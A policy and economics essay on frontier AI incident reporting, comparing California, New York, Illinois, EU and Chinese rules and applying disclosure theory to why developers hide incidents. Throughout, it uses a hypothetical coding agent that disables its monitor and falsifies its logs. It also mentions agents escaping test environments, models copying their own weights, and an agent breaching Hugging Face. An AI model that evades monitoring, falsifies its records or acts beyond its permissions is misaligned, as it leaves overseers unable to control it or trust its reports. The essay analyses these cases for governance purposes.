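Three of these changes affect disclosure after something goes wrong. The amendments limited "certain categories" of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Staff didn't name the categories, but theft of weights and loss of control are the two that now count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments for models they use internally, and instead had to send confidential summaries to Cal OES.

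Other changes made violations harder to detect or prove. The amendments dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a concealed incident lacks the protection that an employee responsible for safety incidents would have. They also exempted a company's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

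Committee staff gave one reason for the whole list, "to address opposition concerns". The bill's supporters may have accepted this because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, warning that it could hold back innovation and give the public a false sense of security. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat offenses, when a model caused serious harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Because it covered models that cost over $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offense would have been at least about $10 million.

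Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, defended SB 53 by saying that it required reports of "carefully defined" incidents and could show that safety does not stifle success. Anthropic supported the bill because it relied on disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047. The company also argued that without a common legal standard, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action formally sponsored SB 53.

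Neither Wiener's statement nor Anthropic's letter explains why a theft of weights should go unreported until it injures someone. One could argue that injuries are easier to identify than increases in risk, so companies would know more clearly when to report and the state would receive fewer trivial filings. But committee staff described the reporting system as a way to identify potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", which is hard to reconcile with a definition that mostly excludes potential harms. Staff also argued for telling the state about internal use on the grounds that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

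*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still thought the amended bill too strict. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before being penalized. They also objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. This objection seems weak, because a report has to contain very little and the company can amend it later. Finally, they warned that the summaries of internal-use risks would attract hackers and foreign adversaries once Cal OES held them.

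The same groups had a better argument about company size. The amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and the groups cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build powerful and potentially risky models. The California Legislature partly conceded this in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

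New York similarly narrowed its rules. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered the theft or escape of a model's weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. It set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The 2026 rewrite replaced the bill's definition of an incident with California's and cut both maximum penalties by 90%. Illinois has since required the independent audits that California dropped, but uses California's definition of an incident.

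### The European duty

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must do this "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't set a specific number of days.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

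- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers far more than the state laws do. If a user killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, the death could be a serious incident in the EU. In California it would probably not be a critical safety incident, because one death is well below the law's threshold for a catastrophe and the developer may never have lost control of the model. But the EU definition still depends on harm, so a developer that stopped a dangerous agent before it caused harm would have no serious incident to report.

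The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it. These run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough. The signatory must send its first report within:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights out of the company, whether by an intruder or by the model itself
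- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

The five-day rule is the most important difference from the American laws. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, European rules would require a report within days, even if nobody had yet used the stolen model.

The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. If the incident continues, the signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. By then, the signatory must also have provided a root cause analysis, covering the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns from its monitoring, which may include data on near misses. An incident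 resolved ten weeks after the first report would require at least four reports, compared with one in California.

Signatories also agree to look for incidents. The Code suggests that they check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and give customers and other users a way to report problems directly. This partly addresses Wei and Heim's concern that developers may be the last to hear about harm after release.

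A company that hasn't signed the Code still has the duty under Article 55, but must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines. A non-signatory that reported a death after three weeks would miss the Code's deadline without automatically breaking the law, and the Commission would have to decide whether the delay was "undue". It would probably use the Code as a benchmark, since its guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's. A non-signatory could also argue that a theft of model weights was not a serious incident if it harmed nobody, because the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

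The maximum fine in the EU is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, Code signatory | EU, non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days from awareness, by type | Without undue delay |
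| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No report | No report | No report | 5 days | Arguably no report |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional, unless the office adds rules | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report | No fixed schedule |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
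| Duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### China's cybersecurity rules

China has much shorter deadlines, but its rules concern cybersecurity in general. The Cyberspace Administration's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures* took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to "network operators" in China, which include any company that runs an online AI service. Most operators have four hours to report an incident that reaches the second-lowest of four severity levels, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of over 5 million yuan. Operators must also report the causes, damage and lessons learned within 30 days of dealing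 with the incident.

These rules require network operators to report sufficiently serious incidents on their own networks. A Chinese AI developer would have to report such an attack on its own servers. But if the developer's model broke into another company's systems, that company would have to report the attack, possibly without knowing that an AI model had carried it out.

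## Who may read what firms file

If the developer of the coding agent that switched off its monitor and falsified its logs decides that this was a critical safety incident, it sends a short report to a state agency. Every three months it also sends a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The public can't read either document in California, New York or Illinois, and probably couldn't get the European equivalents either. The regimes differ more in which officials may read these documents.

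### California

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request an agency's records, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports. Cal OES can therefore refuse a journalist who asks for the report on the coding agent.

California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such an exemption. The Legislature reasoned that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reasoning makes sense while the agent is still running but less sense two years later, and the exemption never expires.

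Within government, incident reports can be shared more widely than internal-risk summaries. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause that allows this doesn't mention other states' regulators. It also doesn't mention internal-risk summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

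The exemption covers only requests for public records. The act doesn't protect a report from a court order, so a hospital suing the developer might obtain a document that a newspaper couldn't. If Cal OES sends a copy to the federal government, that copy falls under federal freedom-of-information law, which has its own exemption for confidential business information.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law covers so few companies that anonymizing the information may be difficult. If Cal OES reviews only one incident in a year, a useful description could identify the developer. A report of no incidents won't show whether nothing happened,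 nothing met the definition, or someone failed to report. Even a bare count could be useful, though, because legislators can ask why Cal OES counted no incidents in a year when the press uncovered a serious one.

### New York and Illinois

According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a guide from an insurance publisher, New York exempts both documents from its freedom-of-information law but lets its AI office share them with "other governmental entities". That phrase seems broad enough to include California's regulator, which has no express power to share its own reports in return. The exemption also covers reports that the office passes on. But a New York statute can't override another state's records law, so public access to a copy held in California would depend on California's rules.

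In New York, only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report. The AI office must consider sending the attorney general what it receives, but it doesn't have to send it. Illinois avoids this problem because its attorney general receives incident reports directly.

Illinois law also requires a public list of the large developers that have filed their ownership statements. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor each year and publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying. The state receives only the redacted audit report, so the auditor may know more about a developer's compliance than the attorney general, who enforces the law, unless the attorney general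 obtains more through an investigation.

### The European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office and national authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, and in particular to protect trade secrets, investigations and national security. They may exchange confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it.

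The AI Act doesn't exempt these filings from the EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001. Any EU citizen or resident can request a document that the Commission holds, even if a company wrote it. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Before withholding a whole document, the Commission must consider releasing part of it, and an applicant can challenge a refusal in court.

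SB 53 rules out any argument by a journalist for access to AI incident reports in California. A journalist can make that argument in the EU but would probably lose. EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents are confidential, including those in merger and state-aid cases, and the Commission would probably claim the same presumption for these reports.

The EU has no quarterly internal-risk summary. The closest equivalent is the model report that signatories of the Code of Practice send to the AI Office. The report covers some internal uses, and signatories agree to publish a summary of it only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

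| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the incident report | Cal OES | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| May pass the incident report to | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other EU authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
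| May pass on the internal-risk summary | No express power | Yes | No express power | No such summary; Article 78 covers the model report |
| Public's right to request the incident report | None | None | None | Yes, with broad exceptions |
| First aggregated report | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | No equivalent in Article 78 |

### Redactions in published documents

California and Illinois also let a developer redact the framework or transparency report it must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

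California doesn't appoint anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary. Firms must keep the unredacted text for five years, which preserves evidence for the attorney general, who would first need a reason to investigate. Illinois's auditors will be able to compare the redacted and unredacted versions routinely.

A developer may not need to redact much, because its transparency report only has to summarize its risk assessments. It must explain blacking out a paragraph about how its model evaded a monitor, but not leaving the subject out of a shorter summary. A summary that misleads readers about catastrophic risk could still break the separate rule against false statements.

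### Public incident databases

Several public databases collect AI incidents, but companies have no legal duty to contribute to them. Wei and Heim describe the best known, including the AI Incident Database, as crowdsourced. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and editors publish the ones they accept. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, launched an incident monitor in 2023 that uses software to search the web for media reports of incidents and classify them.

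Both methods depend on someone outside the company finding out. If the coding agent had deleted a customer's files, the customer might complain online, a reporter might write about it, and the story could reach both databases. If only the company's engineers saw the false log entries, volunteers would have nothing to submit and the OECD's software would have nothing to find. The databases are therefore weakest on unreleased models and internal deployment.

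Counts of published incidents also miss harms from released products. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, in which 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, much of the evidence will be in companies' complaint files. The counts could also rise because the press takes more interest in AI, so they are a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

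Wei and Heim add that the databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. A news story may establish that an agent deleted files, but not what instructions or permissions the agent had.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may disclose what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so a safety researcher who evaluates the coding agent would qualify, but the software engineer who found the false log entries probably wouldn't.

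Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. The criticism has force, but an engineer who doesn't qualify still has some protection. California already protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and SB 53 preserves that right. The engineer could therefore still report a company that hid a critical safety incident.

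Employees have less protection when the company has done something dangerous but legal, as in most near misses. Suppose the company reasonably concludes that the agent's deception didn't increase catastrophic risk enough to require a report. The engineer then has no violation to report and so can't rely on the general protection. A covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger can still go to the attorney general.

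SB 53 gives covered employees fairly strong protection if they sue. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Anonymity may offer little protection in a safety team of five, and Wei and Heim cite evidence that fear of reprisals persists even in anonymous systems.

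These whistleblower protections mostly help information reach the government. They cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to Cal OES or a journalist. Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee and also protects reports to its emergency management agency. Its law appears to contain a drafting error, because the exemption from public-records requests covers employee reports made under section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court might correct the mistake, but until then an employee can't be certain that a report will stay secret.

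The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists employee protections in California's act but not in New York's. New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, fills much of the gap. It protects employees, including former employees and individual contractors, who report a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who reports a near miss that broke no law might therefore be safer in New York than in California.

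In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and sometimes protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time.

### Should the reports be public?

Publishing the reports would let outsiders search them for errors and patterns. A researcher who read reports from two companies might notice that their agents had evaded similar monitors, a similarity neither company could see from its own files. Kolt and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny would also push less cautious developers to invest in safety. Public pollution registers rely on a similar effect.

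Publication could also warn people at risk. None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell customers or victims about a critical safety incident, and even the 24-hour warning of imminent danger goes to an authority. A business that uses a coding agent might never learn that the agent had disabled its developer's monitor.

The public also needs a way to check the regulator. Wei and Heim point out that a regulator may avoid seeking reports that would reflect badly on it. If Cal OES received alarming reports and did nothing, the public might never know.

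The main argument for confidentiality is that companies will be more candid if their reports are kept private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it has an interest in confidentiality, but independent evidence supports its claim. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Aviation's best-known confidential reporting system also offers some protection from penalties.

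This evidence is more relevant to voluntary reports than to mandatory ones, because a company can't lawfully withhold a required report just because the public will read it. But it could interpret the definition of an incident narrowly or write as little as possible. Wei and Heim add that companies worried about lawsuits may keep fewer records, and Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose safety tests may discourage rigorous testing. Keeping reports from the public doesn't fully solve these problems, because the regulator can still sue and a court may order disclosure.

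Security is a stronger reason than trade secrecy to withhold technical details in incident reports. An account of how an agent disabled its monitor could help someone attack a similar system, whereas a report can describe dangerous behavior without revealing the model's architecture or training methods. Trade secrets matter more for internal-risk summaries, which could show competitors how quickly a company is automating its research.

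Regulators usually offer companies confidentiality in exchange for more detail. The states' rules for incident reports are hard to defend on that basis, because they offer confidentiality but accept a report only a few sentences long.

### Partial and delayed release

An agency could publish reports after a delay, much as software companies often keep a security flaw secret until they have fixed it. Wei and Heim caution that AI failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself, so requiring a complete fix first might delay publication indefinitely. A fixed date, with extensions for specific dangers, would avoid this, but none of the three states sets one. The EU's access law comes closest, but its exceptions can last 30 years, and longer for commercial interests.

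Aggregated reports work best when there are many similar events, so they would probably suit near misses better than critical safety incidents. But the reports the states require exclude most near misses.

A tiered system gives different readers different versions of a report. Kolt and colleagues would reserve training details for government. They also suggest anonymizing some of what independent experts and other developers receive, so that only government learns which company made the report. Someone still has to decide what goes into each version. If developers decided, the problem with redactions would recur, while an agency would need staff who could understand the material and keep it secure.

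The industry already has a limited form of information sharing. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for safety and security. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements in the first year, but its brief gives no specific examples that outsiders could check. The Forum prefers voluntary sharing to mandatory reporting for most near misses, and doesn't want sharing to trigger a duty to report. Under that arrangement, a developer could warn its competitors about a problem with a coding agent without telling any regulator.

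## Why firms withhold information: the economic theory

In the simplest economic model of disclosure, firms voluntarily reveal even their bad results, so governments don't need disclosure laws. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Later models identified realistic conditions under which firms withhold information, and AI developers seem to meet most of them.

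### How silence unravels

Suppose many developers have tested their safety controls and received scores between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect), with every score equally common. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it for free. It can't publish a false score, because anyone could check the claim. Customers pay a developer in proportion to the score they expect it to have.

If every developer stays silent, customers assume the average score, 0.5. A developer that scored 0.9 loses money this way, so it publishes, and so do all the others above 0.5. Customers now infer that the silent developers scored below 0.5 and assume an average of 0.25. Developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by publishing too, which lowers the expected score of the rest to 0.125, and so on. In the end, only a developer that scored 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

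The unravelling argument requires an audience that can see which firms have not disclosed. The public can't see whether a developer has filed an incident report in California, so it can't treat the absence of a report as bad news. Unravelling could therefore work for public system cards but not for confidential filings.

It also requires claims that outsiders can check. If customers can't distinguish an honest score of 0.9 from an invented one, they have little reason to pay more for either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Shen and colleagues think that, for some claims about training data, data workers or vendors who know that a statement is wrong may have to prompt the verification.

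### When disclosure is costly

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) studied costly disclosure. Let *c* be the cost of disclosure, measured in the same units as the score, and let *t* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent.

- If it publishes, it receives *t* − *c*.
- If it stays silent, customers group it with everyone who scored below *t*. Scores in that group run evenly from 0 to *t*, so the average is *t*/2, and the developer receives that.
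- It is indifferent when *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

Only developers that score above 2*c* publish, where *c* is the cost of publishing. If the cost is 0.1, the worst fifth stay silent, and customers value each of them at 0.1, their average score. A developer that scored 0.15 would keep only 0.05 after paying to publish, less than the 0.1 it gets by staying silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

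For an AI developer, the main drawback of disclosure is what competitors, attackers and opposing lawyers could learn from it, since posting a document online costs almost nothing. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for AI agents, describes a precedent from the treaty banning biological weapons, where concerns about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. Because a benchmark score reveals very little and a full account of how an agent escaped its test environment could reveal a lot, one would expect developers to publish many scores and few such accounts.

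In this model, forcing the worst fifth to publish would do little good on average for customers, because customers already pay the right price for the silent group as a whole. But in the model, information is useful only for setting prices. A hospital that learned its coding agent could disable monitoring software might also stop using the agent or restrict its permissions.

### When outsiders don't know what a firm knows

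Ronald Dye (1985) made disclosure free again but dropped the assumption that every firm has something to disclose. Suppose that three-quarters of the developers have tested their controls and the rest haven't, and that outsiders can't tell which are which. A tested developer publishes if its score is higher than the average that customers expect from the silent group. The cut-off *t* must therefore equal that average:

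*t* = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × *t* × *t*/2) / (0.25 + 0.75 × *t*)

The numerator adds up the scores of the silent developers. The untested quarter would average 0.5, and the tested developers that score below *t* average *t*/2. The denominator is the share of all developers that are silent. The solution is *t* = 1/3.

The worst third of tested developers therefore stay silent even though publishing is free. A developer that scored 0.05 is treated as if it were worth 0.33, because half of the silent group has nothing to report. Untested developers would like to prove that they aren't hiding anything, but can't easily do so. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that a private auditor couldn't certify that a firm lacks information. The state has a better chance of finding out, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

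Dye's model fits AI incidents well because a developer may not know that one has occurred. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company didn't detect until late September. Criminologists call unrecorded crime the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI incidents. It reports that a dataset from the research lab Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

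A developer that finds a near miss in its logs and says nothing therefore looks the same as one with clean logs, or with logs that nobody reads. Silence becomes more suspicious as outsiders grow more confident in a company's monitoring. If customers believed that 99% of developers had tested their controls, only the worst eleventh of those that had tested would profit from staying silent. This gives companies an awkward incentive to avoid a reputation for careful monitoring, since it makes ignorance harder to claim.

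### The incentive not to look

Dye assumes that some firms have information and others don't. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm doesn't know how much harm its product will cause, but it can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes a good result and hides a bad one. A mandatory rule requires it to publish whatever it finds, so it has less reason to find out.

In the example above, an untested developer receives 1/3 under voluntary disclosure. A tested one receives its own score if that is above 1/3, and otherwise stays silent and receives 1/3, which comes to 0.56 on average. A developer would therefore pay up to about 0.22 for the test. If the law instead requires tested developers to publish their scores, and the state enforces this perfectly, a tested developer receives 0.5 on average. An untested one also receives 0.5, because customers know that a silent developer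 has not run the test, so developers have no financial reason to run it.

Polinsky and Shavell get a milder result because firms in their model can adjust prices to what they learn, so the information still has some value to them. Under mandatory disclosure, if demand falls linearly with price, the firm gains half of what society gains from the information, so it still investigates too little. Either regime can be better for society, because a mandatory rule lets customers learn more of what firms know but may lead firms to investigate less. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when one effect outweighs the other.

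By contrast, the earlier *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that voluntary disclosure gives people an incentive to spend more on acquiring information than is socially worthwhile, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. Some information only helps its owner get a better price, so money spent on finding it is largely wasted from society's point of view. In AI, an example might be a developer that runs 50 benchmarks and publishes the 10 most flattering results. Tests for dangerous behavior are different because someone can act on the results.

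The effect may also be weaker for AI safety tests. When Polinsky and Shavell's model includes safety precautions, a firm chooses them before it learns the risk, so it can't use what it learns to make the product safer. AI developers test models partly to fix them before release, and they would still have that reason to test under any disclosure rule.

Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if an AI law requires a company to report only what its risk assessments contain, and sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has an incentive to do them less rigorously or skip them. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are open to this objection, because each developer's own framework largely determines which assessments it does.

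Incident reporting creates a similar incentive. California's deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that reviews its logs less often will face fewer deadlines.

One remedy is to require firms to investigate risks as well as disclose them. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and require a 30-minute fire test for mattresses but no test of whether the smoke is toxic. An AI regulator would have to choose tests for models whose failures are much harder to predict than those of bicycles or mattresses.

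### What the penalty is worth

Suppose that a company has discovered an incident it must report. If it considered only money, it would report when

cost of reporting < probability of detection × penalty

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $100,000 for a company that thinks it has a 10% chance of getting caught, and at most $500,000 if it thinks the chance is 50%.

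These are small amounts for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). That is about $90 million a day, so the company took in the equivalent of the maximum penalty roughly every 16 minutes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites Bloomberg for third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which shortens the time to about eight minutes.

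The cost of reporting is harder to estimate. If a short, confidential report costs only some of the lawyers' time, an expected penalty of $100,000 might well be enough to make a company file it. But if the company fears a leak that would cost it 0.1% of one week's revenue, the loss would be about $630,000 at the rate of early 2026, more than the expected penalty at a 50% chance of detection. If it fears a lawsuit or a delayed product launch, the cost could run to many millions. The penalty is capped at $1 million however serious the incident, so it is the weakest deterrent for the incidents that a company most wants to hide.

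European fines are much larger, at up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. The maximum fine in 2027 would be around $1 billion, because revenue in 2026 had already passed $33 billion by the end of September. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $100 million, or 1,000 times the Californian figure.

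A larger fine does little if the regulator never hears about the incident. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a formal model in which a reporting duty makes a company work harder to prevent harm. The effect depends on the company's exposure to enforcement multiplied by the duty's effective coverage, which is the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on. If the law covers a quarter of serious incidents, companies report half of those, and half of the reports contain enough detail to act on, effective coverage is one-sixteenth. The company then faces one-sixteenth of the extra pressure it would face under full coverage.

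### Victims and lawsuits

Companies do disclose incidents that no law clearly requires them to report, so the statutory penalty can't be their only reason. Another is that someone else may disclose first. As Arnold and Llerena recount, Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. OpenAI might have come forward anyway. But once a victim has gone public and started to investigate, the chance of detection rises sharply and the developer can't claim ignorance for long. Developers face no such pressure over a near miss that never leaves their own servers.

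The threat of lawsuits can both encourage and discourage disclosure. A company that conceals a danger can face claims over the concealment as well as the harm, and Polinsky and Shavell note that nondisclosure has been an issue in litigation over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. But Hoefer points out that a candid report can give plaintiffs and prosecutors evidence of what engineers knew and when. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It reports signs of this in cyber insurance.

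In theory, liability can make disclosure less important. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result under strict liability, where a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, even if it wasn't careless. Customers know they will be fully compensated, so the level of risk doesn't affect what they buy, and the firm builds the expected cost of harm into its price. If the firm is liable only for carelessness, it takes enough care to avoid paying, and the earlier results about disclosure still apply.

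The strict-liability result is unlikely to hold for a catastrophe, because the developer couldn't pay for the damage. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Victims also can't sue until they find out that an AI system harmed them, and they may need the information the developer is withholding to find that out.

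### Listing on the stock market

A company that sells shares to the American public faces much larger potential claims. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep the statement from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The prospectus became public on 26 October. Shares began trading on 19 November after an offering of about $81 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. If the shares fell by 1% because of an incident that Anthropic should have disclosed, the shares sold in the offering would lose about $800 million in value, 800 times California's maximum penalty.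 To recover that loss, investors would still have to show that the omission was material, and Anthropic could argue that the price fell for other reasons.

About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks, by Nolan's count. One is that misaligned models used inside the company could undermine its safety research or operate outside its intended controls. The company also warns that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because the models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques. The prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

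Readers disagree about how candid this is. Nolan calls the section "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public. Thezvi thinks the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger considerably. Both readings are compatible with securities law, which requires companies to disclose information that matters to the value of the shares. An agent that disabled its own monitor might alarm safety researchers without being material to investors in a company worth $1.5 trillion. A long list of possible risks also protects the company from lawsuits while revealing little about what has already happened, although warning that something could happen may itself mislead investors if it already has.

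In October, shortly before the prospectus became public, Anthropic also disclosed several unintended actions by its models. The timing fits the theory that the listing encouraged candor, but the company had other reasons to disclose. The models had submitted visa applications to a live State Department website and sent a tip to a police force, so outsiders already held part of the evidence. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach in July, when it had no plans to list until 2027, which suggests that firms can disclose incidents without the incentive of a listing.

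### Reputation and rivals

A company may disclose bad news to convince customers that it would tell them about the next problem too. This works best for a company that already sells itself as careful. The State of AI, an industry news site, argues that Anthropic's warnings about existential risk used to do the company little harm because they set it apart from its competitors. Specific incident reports are a more convincing signal, since a company with worse incidents would lose more by doing the same.

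But Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. If journalists and legislators focus on the developer that published a detailed account, its quieter rivals benefit.

Disclosures by rivals can make silence harder to maintain. If two developers report that their agents evaded monitoring, outsiders will suspect that a third developer with similar agents has seen the same thing. In Dye's model, outsiders then believe that a larger share of firms is informed, so fewer firms can profit from staying silent. But a company might also wait for a rival to reveal a shared problem and take most of the criticism. Polinsky and Shavell avoid this complication by assuming that each firm makes a different product, so one firm's test reveals nothing about another's product. That assumption seems doubtful for large language models.

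### Predictions and missing numbers

The economic models predict that developers will disclose incidents that affected outsiders more often than equally serious ones that stayed inside the company. They also predict that, as reporting becomes less burdensome, developers will start disclosing moderately bad results first and the worst ones last, and that a duty to disclose test results, without a duty to run the tests, will lead to less testing. Researchers could test these predictions with the right data.

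Most of the necessary data doesn't exist. The probability of detection, for example, is the share of hidden incidents that come to light, and outsiders don't know how many incidents companies hid. The cost of disclosure is also private, and a company that wants to stay silent has reason to exaggerate it.

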